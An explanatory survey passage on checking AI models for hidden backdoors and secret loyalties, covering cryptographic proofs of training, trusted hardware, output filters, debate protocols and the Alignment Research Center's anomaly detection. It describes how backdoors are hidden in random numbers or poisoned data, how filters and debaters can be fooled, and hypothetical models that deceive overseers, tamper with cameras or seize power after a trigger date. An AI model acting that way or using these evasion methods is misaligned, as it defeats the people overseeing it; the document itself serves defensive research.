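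Software developers use reproducible builds to deal with a similar problem. Anyone can compile the source code and check that the result is identical to the distributed program. Training runs don't normally repeat exactly, partly because processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on making training repeatable. A full repeat also costs as much as the original run, which is one reason for interest in cryptographic proofs of training.

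Even an exact repeat would not reveal a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, because using the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor. The company therefore needs a source of randomness that no single person controls. For example, several people could each write a random whole number from 0 to 999 and seal it in an envelope, then open all the envelopes together and keep the last three digits of the sum. The result is random as long as at least one person chose at random and nobody saw another's number before choosing.

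The company could also keep the details of its audits and data filters from most of its staff, so that an insider can't practise evading them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that secrecy about the filters would slow work and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system.

Executives can't credibly certify that a model isn't loyal to them, so outsiders need to check. A government auditor may have a conflict of interest too. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* argues that the only US agencies positioned to look for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has enormous leverage over the companies that build the models. A president who wanted a loyal model could pressure both the developer and the auditor.

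Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This protects against an insider at one company, as long as the same attacker hasn't compromised the others.

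## Can a developer prove that a model was trained honestly?

The undetectability theorems concern an inspector who receives only the finished model. The bank could instead ask Snoogle to prove how it made the classifier. If the proof shows that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data with properly random numbers, the classifier is honestly trained by definition, and the bank doesn't need to search it for planted backdoors. Interactive proofs, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, make such a proof possible in principle.

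### Checking a sum without adding it up

In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim about a large computation. A verifier with much less computing power tests the claim by asking questions that contain random numbers. The proof needs two properties:

- *Completeness.* If the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier almost certainly accepts.
- *Soundness.* If the claim is false, no strategy gives the prover more than a negligible chance of acceptance.

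For example, the prover might claim that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy add up to 9 when x and y each run over 0 and 1.

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 1 is 36. The prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 36, and sends f(5, y) = 16y + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 26 = 36.
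3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, for which 16y + 10 is 58. She works out f(5, 3) herself, also gets 58, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed the sum was 10. To pass the first check, it would have to send a wrong line, such as 8x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong line almost certainly gives a wrong value at the verifier's random x, and the prover then has another false claim to defend. If the verifier chooses from 101 numbers (and does all arithmetic modulo 101), the prover's chance of passing with a false claim is at most 2 in 101. The system for language models in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, which makes the chance negligible.

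This method, called the sumcheck protocol, saves no work when there are only four values to add. With 30 variables there are about a billion values, but the verifier checks only 30 short formulas and evaluates f once. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the verifier can check those products the same way. For other operations, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

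In practical systems, the prover usually computes the verifier's random questions by hashing all the messages so far, so it can write the proof out once and anyone can check it later. The proof is usually also zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Snoogle could then satisfy an outside auditor without showing her the weights or the data.

To prove a whole training run, Snoogle first commits to the data and the starting weights by publishing short codes that stop it from changing them later. It then proves that it computed every training step correctly. The final weights have to match the delivered model, so Snoogle can't attach a signature checker after training.

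### A true proof of a backdoored model

Goldwasser and colleagues noticed that a model can contain a backdoor even when such a proof is correct. Snoogle plants the backdoor in a Random Fourier Features network by running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers. It can therefore truthfully prove that the algorithm, given that data and some list of random numbers, produces this classifier.

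Honest training could produce the backdoored classifier, but this is extremely unlikely. If, for a given key, each of 1,000 features independently has a one in ten chance of falling close enough to a half-integer by accident, the probability that they all do is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bank doesn't know the key, so it can't tell that anything unlikely has happened.

The proof therefore has to cover where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this.

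*The bank supplies the random numbers.* It only has to send a short seed for a pseudorandom generator, but it should keep the seed secret until Snoogle has committed to everything Snoogle is allowed to choose. Someone who knows the current weights can design or reorder training data to push them in a chosen direction.

*Snoogle proves that it sampled its random numbers properly.* It could compute them from something that it can't easily control. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) derives the seed from a hash of the whole training set and a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose. Changing one letter in one document changes all the random numbers unpredictably. Snoogle could still try many seeds and keep the one it liked best. The 32-bit number alone allows about four billion attempts, and trivial edits to the data allow more. That is far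 too few to find starting weights with a property that has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but it could be enough to find ones with a property that only one honest start in a billion has.

*Several servers flip coins together.* This works like the sealed envelopes in the previous section, with servers instead of people.

### Proving the result instead of the training

A bank that doesn't care how Snoogle trained a classifier could ask for a proof that the classifier is about as accurate as possible. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised this problem in 2021, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). They asked whether someone can verify the result of learning with far fewer resources than it would take to learn it again.

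This is easy if some rule in the agreed class is always right, because the bank can test Snoogle's rule on fresh examples. According to *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024), the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, regardless of the length of the inputs. An error of 1 per cent requires on the order of 10,000 examples.

Honest training is harder to prove when no rule is perfect. Suppose Snoogle delivers an income cut-off that is wrong about 11 per cent of applicants. A test can confirm that figure, but not whether another cut-off would be wrong about only 5 per cent. Snoogle could settle this by pointing out two groups, each making up 10 per cent of past customers. The first group earned less than £25,000 and repaid their loans, and the second earned more than £35,000 and defaulted. A cut-off of £25,000 or more wrongly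 refuses everyone in the first group, and a lower one wrongly approves everyone in the second. So every cut-off is wrong about at least 10 per cent of applicants, and Snoogle's is within one percentage point of the best. The bank only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

A single cut-off is easy to learn, so verification saves the bank few examples. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff found a richer class for which verification needs far fewer examples than learning, and another class for which it needs nearly as many.

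*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the guarantee is relative to a given distribution and class of rules. The guarantee also limits only the average error, which a signature backdoor leaves unchanged. Snoogle could therefore truthfully prove that its backdoored classifier is nearly optimal.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't train the model to do well on them. Proving this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, based on adding up timings for separate operations rather than timing complete proofs. Despite its name, the system proves a test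 result, so like any other test it can miss behavior that appears only with a rare trigger. Liang and colleagues chose this approach because they think proving a language model's full training would take too much computation to be practical.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

In 2023, Sun, Bai and colleagues wrote in *zkDL* that they knew of no earlier zero-knowledge proof of training that could handle a network with a million weights. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, proves complete training steps for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes 882 seconds, about 15 minutes, to prove one step.

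Liao and colleagues scaled proofs of training to a model with 13 billion weights by using a less computationally demanding method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This form of fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only some small added matrices. For the largest model, proving one step on one training example took about four minutes, plus nine for the commitments. Verification took less than four seconds. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 examples would take about three months on one graphics processor (GPU), although several GPUs could presumably share the work.

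This proof doesn't cover how the frozen weights were trained, so a backdoor in them could survive. It also doesn't verify that the starting values of the added matrices are random, so the client would still have to make sure that the trainer hadn't chosen them.

### Checking the training record

Choi and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by giving up mathematical certainty. The developer gives the verifier the training data, the code and a series of weights saved during the run. The verifier retrains a few stretches and compares the results. For the rest, she relies on the observation that a model predicts text it has just trained on better than it predicts similar new text, and that the difference is greatest immediately after training. If the developer claims to have used certain documents between two saved versions, the later version should show this effect on those documents. The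 verifier only has to test about 1 per cent of them.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, and confirmed the memory effect on models of up to a billion weights. The tests took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. They detected records that joined two different runs, and records that listed data the developer had never used.

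They are much weaker against data that the developer used but left out of the record, because the verifier can't test documents she hasn't seen. Retraining a stretch would reveal an addition there, but she has to pick the right one. The 250 poisoned documents from the previous section would make up only about 0.06 per cent of the text in one of this run's 18 stretches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through a little extra data or small changes to the weights.

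### Running the training again

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes that an auditor repeat the entire training run. The trainer and the auditor each hash their weights at regular intervals, then combine the hashes in pairs, level by level, into a tree with a single hash at the top that depends on all the others. If the two top hashes match, the audit ends. If they differ, the parties work down the tree to find the first interval where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 saved versions of the weights. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only that interval.

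The two runs have to match to the last bit, since any difference changes the hash. Different types of GPU round differently, so the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each operation, and records which way it rounded whenever the result was close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers would give 2 and 3. The auditor follows the record and rounds down, so both get 2.

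With this method, Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training runs exactly across three types of GPU. They trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-weight GPT-2. On the network that Kaizen uses, a training step took about 6 seconds. They report 22 minutes for Kaizen, which is somewhat more than Liang and colleagues' figure.

A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding record to steer the result slightly. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis for later work. A more serious problem is that the auditor reuses the trainer's random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues give undetectable backdoors as one reason to verify training, and their audit would catch an added signature checker. But it would reproduce a backdoor hidden in the random numbers unless someone other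 than the trainer had supplied them.

### Trusting the chip

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor measures the software as it starts and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote client can check the signature before trusting the program's output, a procedure called attestation.

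The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the data that GPUs send one another, and it varies widely. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending the data in fewer, larger batches cut the GPT-2 figure to about three times. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of only 10 to 13 per cent for models with about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. The two studies also used different ways of dividing the work among the GPUs, so their results aren't directly comparable.

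Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed that the security held. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. The signature also shows only which program started, so someone still has to check that the program does what the developer claims.

Trusted hardware can handle the random numbers too. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a protected part of the main processor holds the random numbers and updates the model, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic. The protected part recomputes a random selection of the GPU's results to catch cheating.

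### How far this is from frontier training

| Method | Largest model | Cost | What the client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of full training steps (Kaizen) | 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | About 5 to 13 minutes per example | Cryptographic assumptions and the original model |
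| Tests of the training record (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million weights | About 1.3 per cent extra, plus any retraining | That no one has found a way to fool the tests |
| Repeating the run (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | A second run, at 1.3 to 1.7 times the normal time | At least one honest auditor, who sees the weights and data |
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion weights | 10 to 13 per cent extra | The manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys |

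Developers rarely publish the size of their largest models, but some models that anyone can download have about a trillion weights, about 100,000 times as many as Kaizen's network. Proving time also grows with the number of training steps. Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 took 18,000 steps to train. Proving that many steps at Kaizen's speed would take six months, and the Kaizen step that Srivastava and colleagues describe processed only 16 images, whereas each GPT-2 step processed nearly half a million tokens.

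Trusted hardware comes closest to frontier training in model size and overhead. But Asad and Grunseid used a single machine with eight GPUs, while frontier developers train on many thousands. They expect encrypting traffic between machines to be harder, and they didn't measure its overhead.

Much of today's training also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. The data from these attempts don't exist before training starts, so the developer can't compute a seed from them. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply in this case.

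### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if Snoogle could easily prove every step of its training, using the bank's random numbers, the proof would not rule out a backdoor. It would show that Snoogle used the stated data, but someone could have poisoned those data, and honest training on poisoned data can install a backdoor.

The proof would block most of the ways that known cryptographic backdoors get into a model. An attacker could still poison the labels, which Kaneko's theorem limits, or design training inputs around a secret key, which no theorem covers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data usually leave statistical traces, because existing spectral methods can often detect such data.

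A proof of training also doesn't show that the recipe is safe, only that the developer followed it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this the more serious limitation. The proof is enough if the bank knows exactly which algorithm it wants and lacks only the computers to run it. But many clients hire a company like Snoogle for its expertise. Snoogle might recommend an architecture with a "validation module" that is really a signature checker, then prove that it followed its own recommendation perfectly. The bank would need an independent expert to review the recipe, or a standard recipe that many people had already examined. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the problem open.

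Finally, a model can behave badly even if its developer trained it honestly. A proof that the developer followed the training recipe would not make deceptive alignment any less likely. It would guarantee that the training record is genuine. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such a record to recognise triggers, but researchers don't yet know how.

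## Can each output be checked instead of the model?

If the bank checked each of the classifier's decisions, it would catch a decision corrupted by a trigger the same way it catches any other wrong decision. But the check has to use little compute, so the checker will usually be much weaker than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that weak checkers fail on some models if they use only inputs and outputs. Other methods do better by requiring the model to supply evidence for its answer.

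### Filters weaker than the model

Chatbot developers often add a filter, a smaller program that blocks dangerous prompts (a prompt filter) or dangerous answers (an output filter). Ball and colleagues study filters built with query access to the model but no access to its weights. A filter must also let harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything.

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, however many processors the solver uses. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell from the harmless ones. Three related theorems change the assumptions or the type of filter:

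| Type of filter | Filters that fail | Assumption | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | None |
| Prompt | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
| Prompt | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption | The attacker knows a public key that belongs to the model |
| Output | All polynomial-time filters, even slower ones than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Harm is itself hard to recognise |

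A fifth theorem covers filters that may edit a prompt as well as reject it, and links them to watermarks, hidden marks that let a developer prove that its model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, there are models that a filter limited to such edits can't make safe.

In the formal version of the main theorem, "much faster" means that the filter's running time is below t^ε, where t is roughly the time the model takes to produce one token and ε is some constant below 1. If ε were 1/2 and t were a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million steps, so it wouldn't cover a filter that did a tenth as much work as the model.

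The output theorem depends on how hard it is to recognise harm. Its proof constructs a harmful model and a standard of harm together, and neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. They are more concerned with outputs such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients.

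Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't achieve safety and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This goes further than their theorems, which show that unfilterable models exist but not that any model in use is one. Ball and colleagues also call the behaviour of the constructed models contrived. But the theorems do rule out a general guarantee that a much weaker filter alone will make an arbitrary untrusted model safe.

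### Answers that come with a proof

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is right. They use interactive proofs, as in the previous section, but the claim now concerns one answer instead of a whole training run. The verifier is an ordinary program that someone has written for one type of question. Soundness here means that, for every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover,

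Pr[the verifier accepts y] ≤ s,

where s is a small number that the verifier's designer can prove.

"Every prover" includes a model with a backdoor. If a trigger makes the model give a wrong answer, the verifier rejects that answer with probability at least 1 − s. This guarantee doesn't depend on finding the backdoor, so it holds even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable.

The guarantee that the model can prove its *correct* answers holds only on average. A model is "β-Self-Proving" if the verifier accepts its answer to a random question with probability at least β. A backdoor can therefore still make the model fail to prove its answers to particular questions. If the bank approved only applications with a valid proof, Snoogle could no longer sell undeserved approvals, but it could still block an approval that a customer deserved.

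Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. A claim of 1 would fail the first check whatever numbers the model supplied, because adding or subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53. A claim of 106 would fail the second check because 106 doesn't divide 159. No false claim can pass both checks, so s is zero.

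They trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

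Even the best model failed to prove 4 per cent of its answers, and most of those unproven answers were correct. Training with rewards took over a month on one GPU, while runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. Each model learned only one task, which a conventional program already does perfectly. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but it does not yet show that this is useful.

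Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their reward method. This training makes a model more likely to pass a check, but it gives no worst-case guarantee by itself, because a triggered answer is caught only if someone runs a sound verifier on it.

Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, although the prover may need an infeasible amount of time. The bank's main difficulty is defining a correct decision. If its policy is to approve everyone whose income is at least three times the repayments, a verifier can check each decision against signed payslips. But if the classifier predicts who will repay, the bank can't prove a decision correct when it makes it, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay.

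A trained verifier could check answers to questions that are hard to define, which is the approach *Neural Interactive Proofs* takes. But the verifier may have faults of its own, and without a proof that it has none, the guarantee no longer holds for every input.

### Debate before a human judge

Some answers require human judgement to check. Theorists model this judgement as an oracle, which a verifier can query but nobody can write out as a program. Classical interactive proofs don't work in general for computations that consult an oracle. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed to solve this with a second prover. In their method, called debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a human decides who wins.

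Suppose one model has written a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which depends on the installed version of a library. The human only has to look up that version, without needing to understand the rest of the code.

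The original theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgements is also fixed, so a person checking a legal contract would read the same small number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. However, the model must write out its complete argument in steps that a human could judge. For the software, this would mean documentation that explains how and why every piece of the code works.

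Debate also requires one debater to be honest about the question. If the bank used two copies of Snoogle's model, the same trigger could corrupt both, and the second copy might not challenge the first copy's false claim. The human would then have no dispute to settle. The bank would need an opponent that is about as capable as Snoogle's model and comes from a supplier Snoogle couldn't influence.

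### A flaw that neither side can find

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work, so researchers would prefer a recursive debate, in which one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a human can judge what remains. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a serious problem with this method. A dishonest debater can make an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

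For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that 6,895,601 is prime. In fact it is 1,931 × 3,571, as in the first section. Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 2,626. The dishonest debater therefore splits the claim into five:

1. There is no factor from 2 to 525.
2. There is no factor from 526 to 1,050.
3. There is no factor from 1,051 to 1,575.
4. There is no factor from 1,576 to 2,100.
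5. There is no factor from 2,101 to 2,625.

Only the fourth claim is false. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. If it disputes any of the other four claims, it loses, because those are true. If it happens to pick the fourth, the dishonest debater splits that range into five again. If the honest debater picks at random each time, it has about a one in 2,600 chance of reaching 1,931.

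A computer could factor this number instantly, but not a 600-digit one. A judge who understood the quick test could also run it and end the debate. The problem is more serious when the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but the judge can't check the reasons. Obfuscated arguments also arose without special effort in Barnes and Christiano's experiments.

### Estimating where the flaw is

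*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round the human's judgement replaces the estimator's. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

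In the example, one of the five claims is false but the estimator can't identify which, so it gives each an 80 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a true claim, this estimate is 20 percentage points too low. When the prover splits that claim's range into five, the estimator gives each part a 96 per cent chance and is only 4 points too low. By the fifth round the error is about 0.03 points. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can therefore gain hardly anything from its obfuscated argument.

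This also makes it harder for an honest prover to win, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on many true subclaims. The theorem therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose that 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most studies support it. Discrediting 15 of the 60 would remove the majority. If someone picked those 15 at random, each supporting study would have a one in four chance of being discredited, and the conclusion would always fall, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof with 1,000 steps, one wrong step ruins the proof, so ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for less precise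 ones.

If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Stability does not affect the protection against false claims. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting. The estimator must be accurate enough to keep a dishonest prover's reward clearly below this. Ignoring constants, the bound on the number of times the debate must run the prover's model is

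q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each round, n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward that a dishonest prover might still gain. With q = 5, d = 5 and ρ = 4, η must be below 1/4,096, and the bound exceeds 300 trillion. Five rounds of splitting into five produce only 3,125 final claims, so it would be far cheaper to check them all. The method can save work only on much longer arguments that are also more stable. The theorem also proves only that a good enough estimator exists, since the procedure in the proof needs to know the correct answers.

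The theorem's most important limitation for cryptographic backdoors is that it covers only average rewards across many questions. If the prover is wrong on one question in 10³⁸, its average reward barely changes, so training with this protocol barely penalizes the backdoor. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the estimator would win a debate about the question that triggers the backdoor.

### One model and a few human checks

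Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether debaters would be equally able and whether one of them would be truthful. They try to use a single prover instead. A 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that this can't work for some computations that consult an oracle. For instance, if a conclusion depends on 10,000 human answers all being right, the verifier may have to check every one.

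Chen and colleagues therefore consider "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. Suppose a conclusion would survive errors in 5 per cent of the answers. To prove a false conclusion, the model must falsify more than 5 per cent of them, and 59 random checks have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a false answer. The full protocols also make the model show that it asked the right questions. The number of checks depends on ε and on how much later questions depend on earlier answers, but not directly on the total number of answers.

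Some of these protocols work even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Their guarantee applies to each input separately, so it covers answers to inputs that trigger a backdoor, and they don't require an honest second model. This makes them better suited than prover-estimator debate to guarding against a hidden backdoor, as long as the computation is robust.

Many important computations must be correct in every part. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract. If a contract has 10,000 clauses and Snoogle's model has corrupted one, checking 59 clauses at random would find it only about once in 170 attempts. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would reduce human mistakes, but only one in 10,000 questions would be about the corrupt clause.

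The other result concerns oracles that behave like a polynomial of low degree. Any database can be converted into this form, and the verifier then needs to consult it only once. But human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

### Outputs that are hard to check

These methods are most useful when someone can state exactly what a correct output is, as with a calculation or a program that must meet a written specification. A sound verifier then protects the client from wrong answers, no matter what is hidden in the model. Open-ended actions are much harder to check. If a company asks an AI agent to negotiate with its suppliers, no single result is correct, and the harm from a bad deal may take years to appear. Ball and colleagues argue that sometimes we can find out how harmful an action is only by carrying it out.

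Even a perfect check of correctness would pass harmful outputs that are correct, such as accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. A model can also do harm through its choice among several correct outputs. If two suppliers are equally good and one belongs to its principal, a secretly loyal model can always recommend that one and prove that no other supplier is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a similar open problem in debate, where a model might hide information in its choice of subclaims. A client can remove this freedom with a tie-break rule that leaves only one correct output. Such a rule is easy to write for a choice between two suppliers, but much harder for a business plan or a long piece of software.

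## How have worst-case alignment researchers changed their aims?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, has for years studied how a model arrives at its outputs, since a developer can still investigate this when nobody can check the outputs directly. ARC has written openly about its changes of plan. In 2021, *ARC's first technical report* referred to a plan for "solving alignment in the worst case". By 2026, ARC hoped to estimate how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, using what it could learn by watching the model train. ARC made some of the changes in between in direct response to hardness results. Others began earlier, and the theorems later strengthened the case for them.

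### A narrower promise

No model is right every time, so Christiano looked for a more modest property, which he called acceptability, that a worst-case guarantee could cover. Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists two conditions it has to meet. Users should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptability shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. A loan classifier that misjudges an unusual applicant would therefore be acceptable, but one that approves a loan because it recognises Snoogle's signature would not.

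For triggers that evaluators can't make, such as the factors of RSA-2048, Christiano proposed letting a second model describe the dangerous situation without producing the trigger. He had to limit which descriptions it could use. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is fair, but "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" is not, because any model behaves badly in that situation by definition.

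Hubinger replaced this limit with probabilities. For each description, an overseer estimates how likely the situation is to arise in use, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of encountering the factors of RSA-2048, and a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving when it does, the description contributes a risk of 9 per cent, and training penalises the model accordingly. The unfair description adds little to a good model's penalty, because the situation it describes would hardly ever arise. The aim has changed from showing that the model never misbehaves to showing that it very probably won't.

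Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened version of the model itself, with humans involved at least at first, so a deceptive model might corrupt its own oversight. He replied that the method only has to work on the models that training passes through, not on every possible model. If developers trust an early version, they can use it to find where unacceptable behaviour first appeared in later versions, then retrain from just before that point. By halving the range each time, they could search a million saved versions in about 20 checks, provided the behaviour persists once it appears. Hubinger had thus stopped asking for a method that could judge any finished model. Three years later, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some finished models defeat every efficient method of inspection.

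### Rejecting ideas on paper

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed a problem that arises even if a model's predictions are excellent. The model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program chooses the actions whose predicted results look best. Some actions would tamper with the cameras. If an AI system guards a bank vault, for example, taping a photograph of the money in front of the camera produces an image that looks as good as one of the real money. To predict that image correctly, the model may have to represent that the photograph is there. The problem is to train the model to report such facts when the cameras don't show them.

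The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that it is unsatisfied with a proposed algorithm if it can see any plausible story in which the algorithm eventually breaks down. This standard lets researchers reject most ideas without building anything. For instance, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes to learn a user's intentions from her feedback and then train a system to carry them out. A system that deceived the user could earn excellent feedback, so the basic proposal fails ARC's test.

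Researchers also looked for counterexamples to proposals for the vault problem. One proposal is to ask the AI to run an experiment that would expose any tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a case in which the AI has also tampered with the sensors that record the experiment or the equipment that performs it.

Cryptographers work in much the same way, rejecting a scheme after a single successful attack. But they accept any attack that runs in polynomial time, however contrived, whereas ARC looks for a failure that could plausibly occur in a trained model. ARC admits that its method may still completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models, so it could reject a technique that works on every network anyone will ever train.

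Experiments on easier versions of the problem have gone well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) studies models that give untruthful answers in certain contexts. Simple linear tests of a model's middle layers could usually recover the correct answer. On a standard measure of how well a test separates true from false, the best one closed 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to build the test. These results are useful but wouldn't satisfy ARC, because one can easily imagine a more capable model whose knowledge no simple test can recover.

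### From the model to the input

ARC's 2024 post on backdoors presents run-time detection as a way around the undetectable backdoors described in 2022. ARC was working on one such method, mechanistic anomaly detection, before it proved its own theorems about backdoors.

Mark Xu of ARC explained mechanistic anomaly detection on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP by comparing it to quality control in a factory. A factory that can't define a bad widget can still reject any widget whose measurements are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same principle to a model's reasoning. Suppose that a model checks every day whether it is before day 50, behaves well if it is, and otherwise tries to seize power. Its developers train it only on days 1 to 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that this check always comes out true. On day 50 the check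 comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the model is about to do.

Xu hoped the same detector would catch camera tampering. In training, the camera shows money because there is money in the vault. If it shows money because of a photograph, the usual explanation fails again.

Harmless things can be new too. A model trained before 2024 has never seen the date 2024, so a detector that flags every unfamiliar value would raise a false alarm on 1 January. Xu therefore considers two cases. If the inputs in use come from the same source as the training inputs, the developer can flag everything new, because after a million clean samples something new should turn up only about once in a million inputs. If the inputs come from a different source, new things turn up often and this argument fails.

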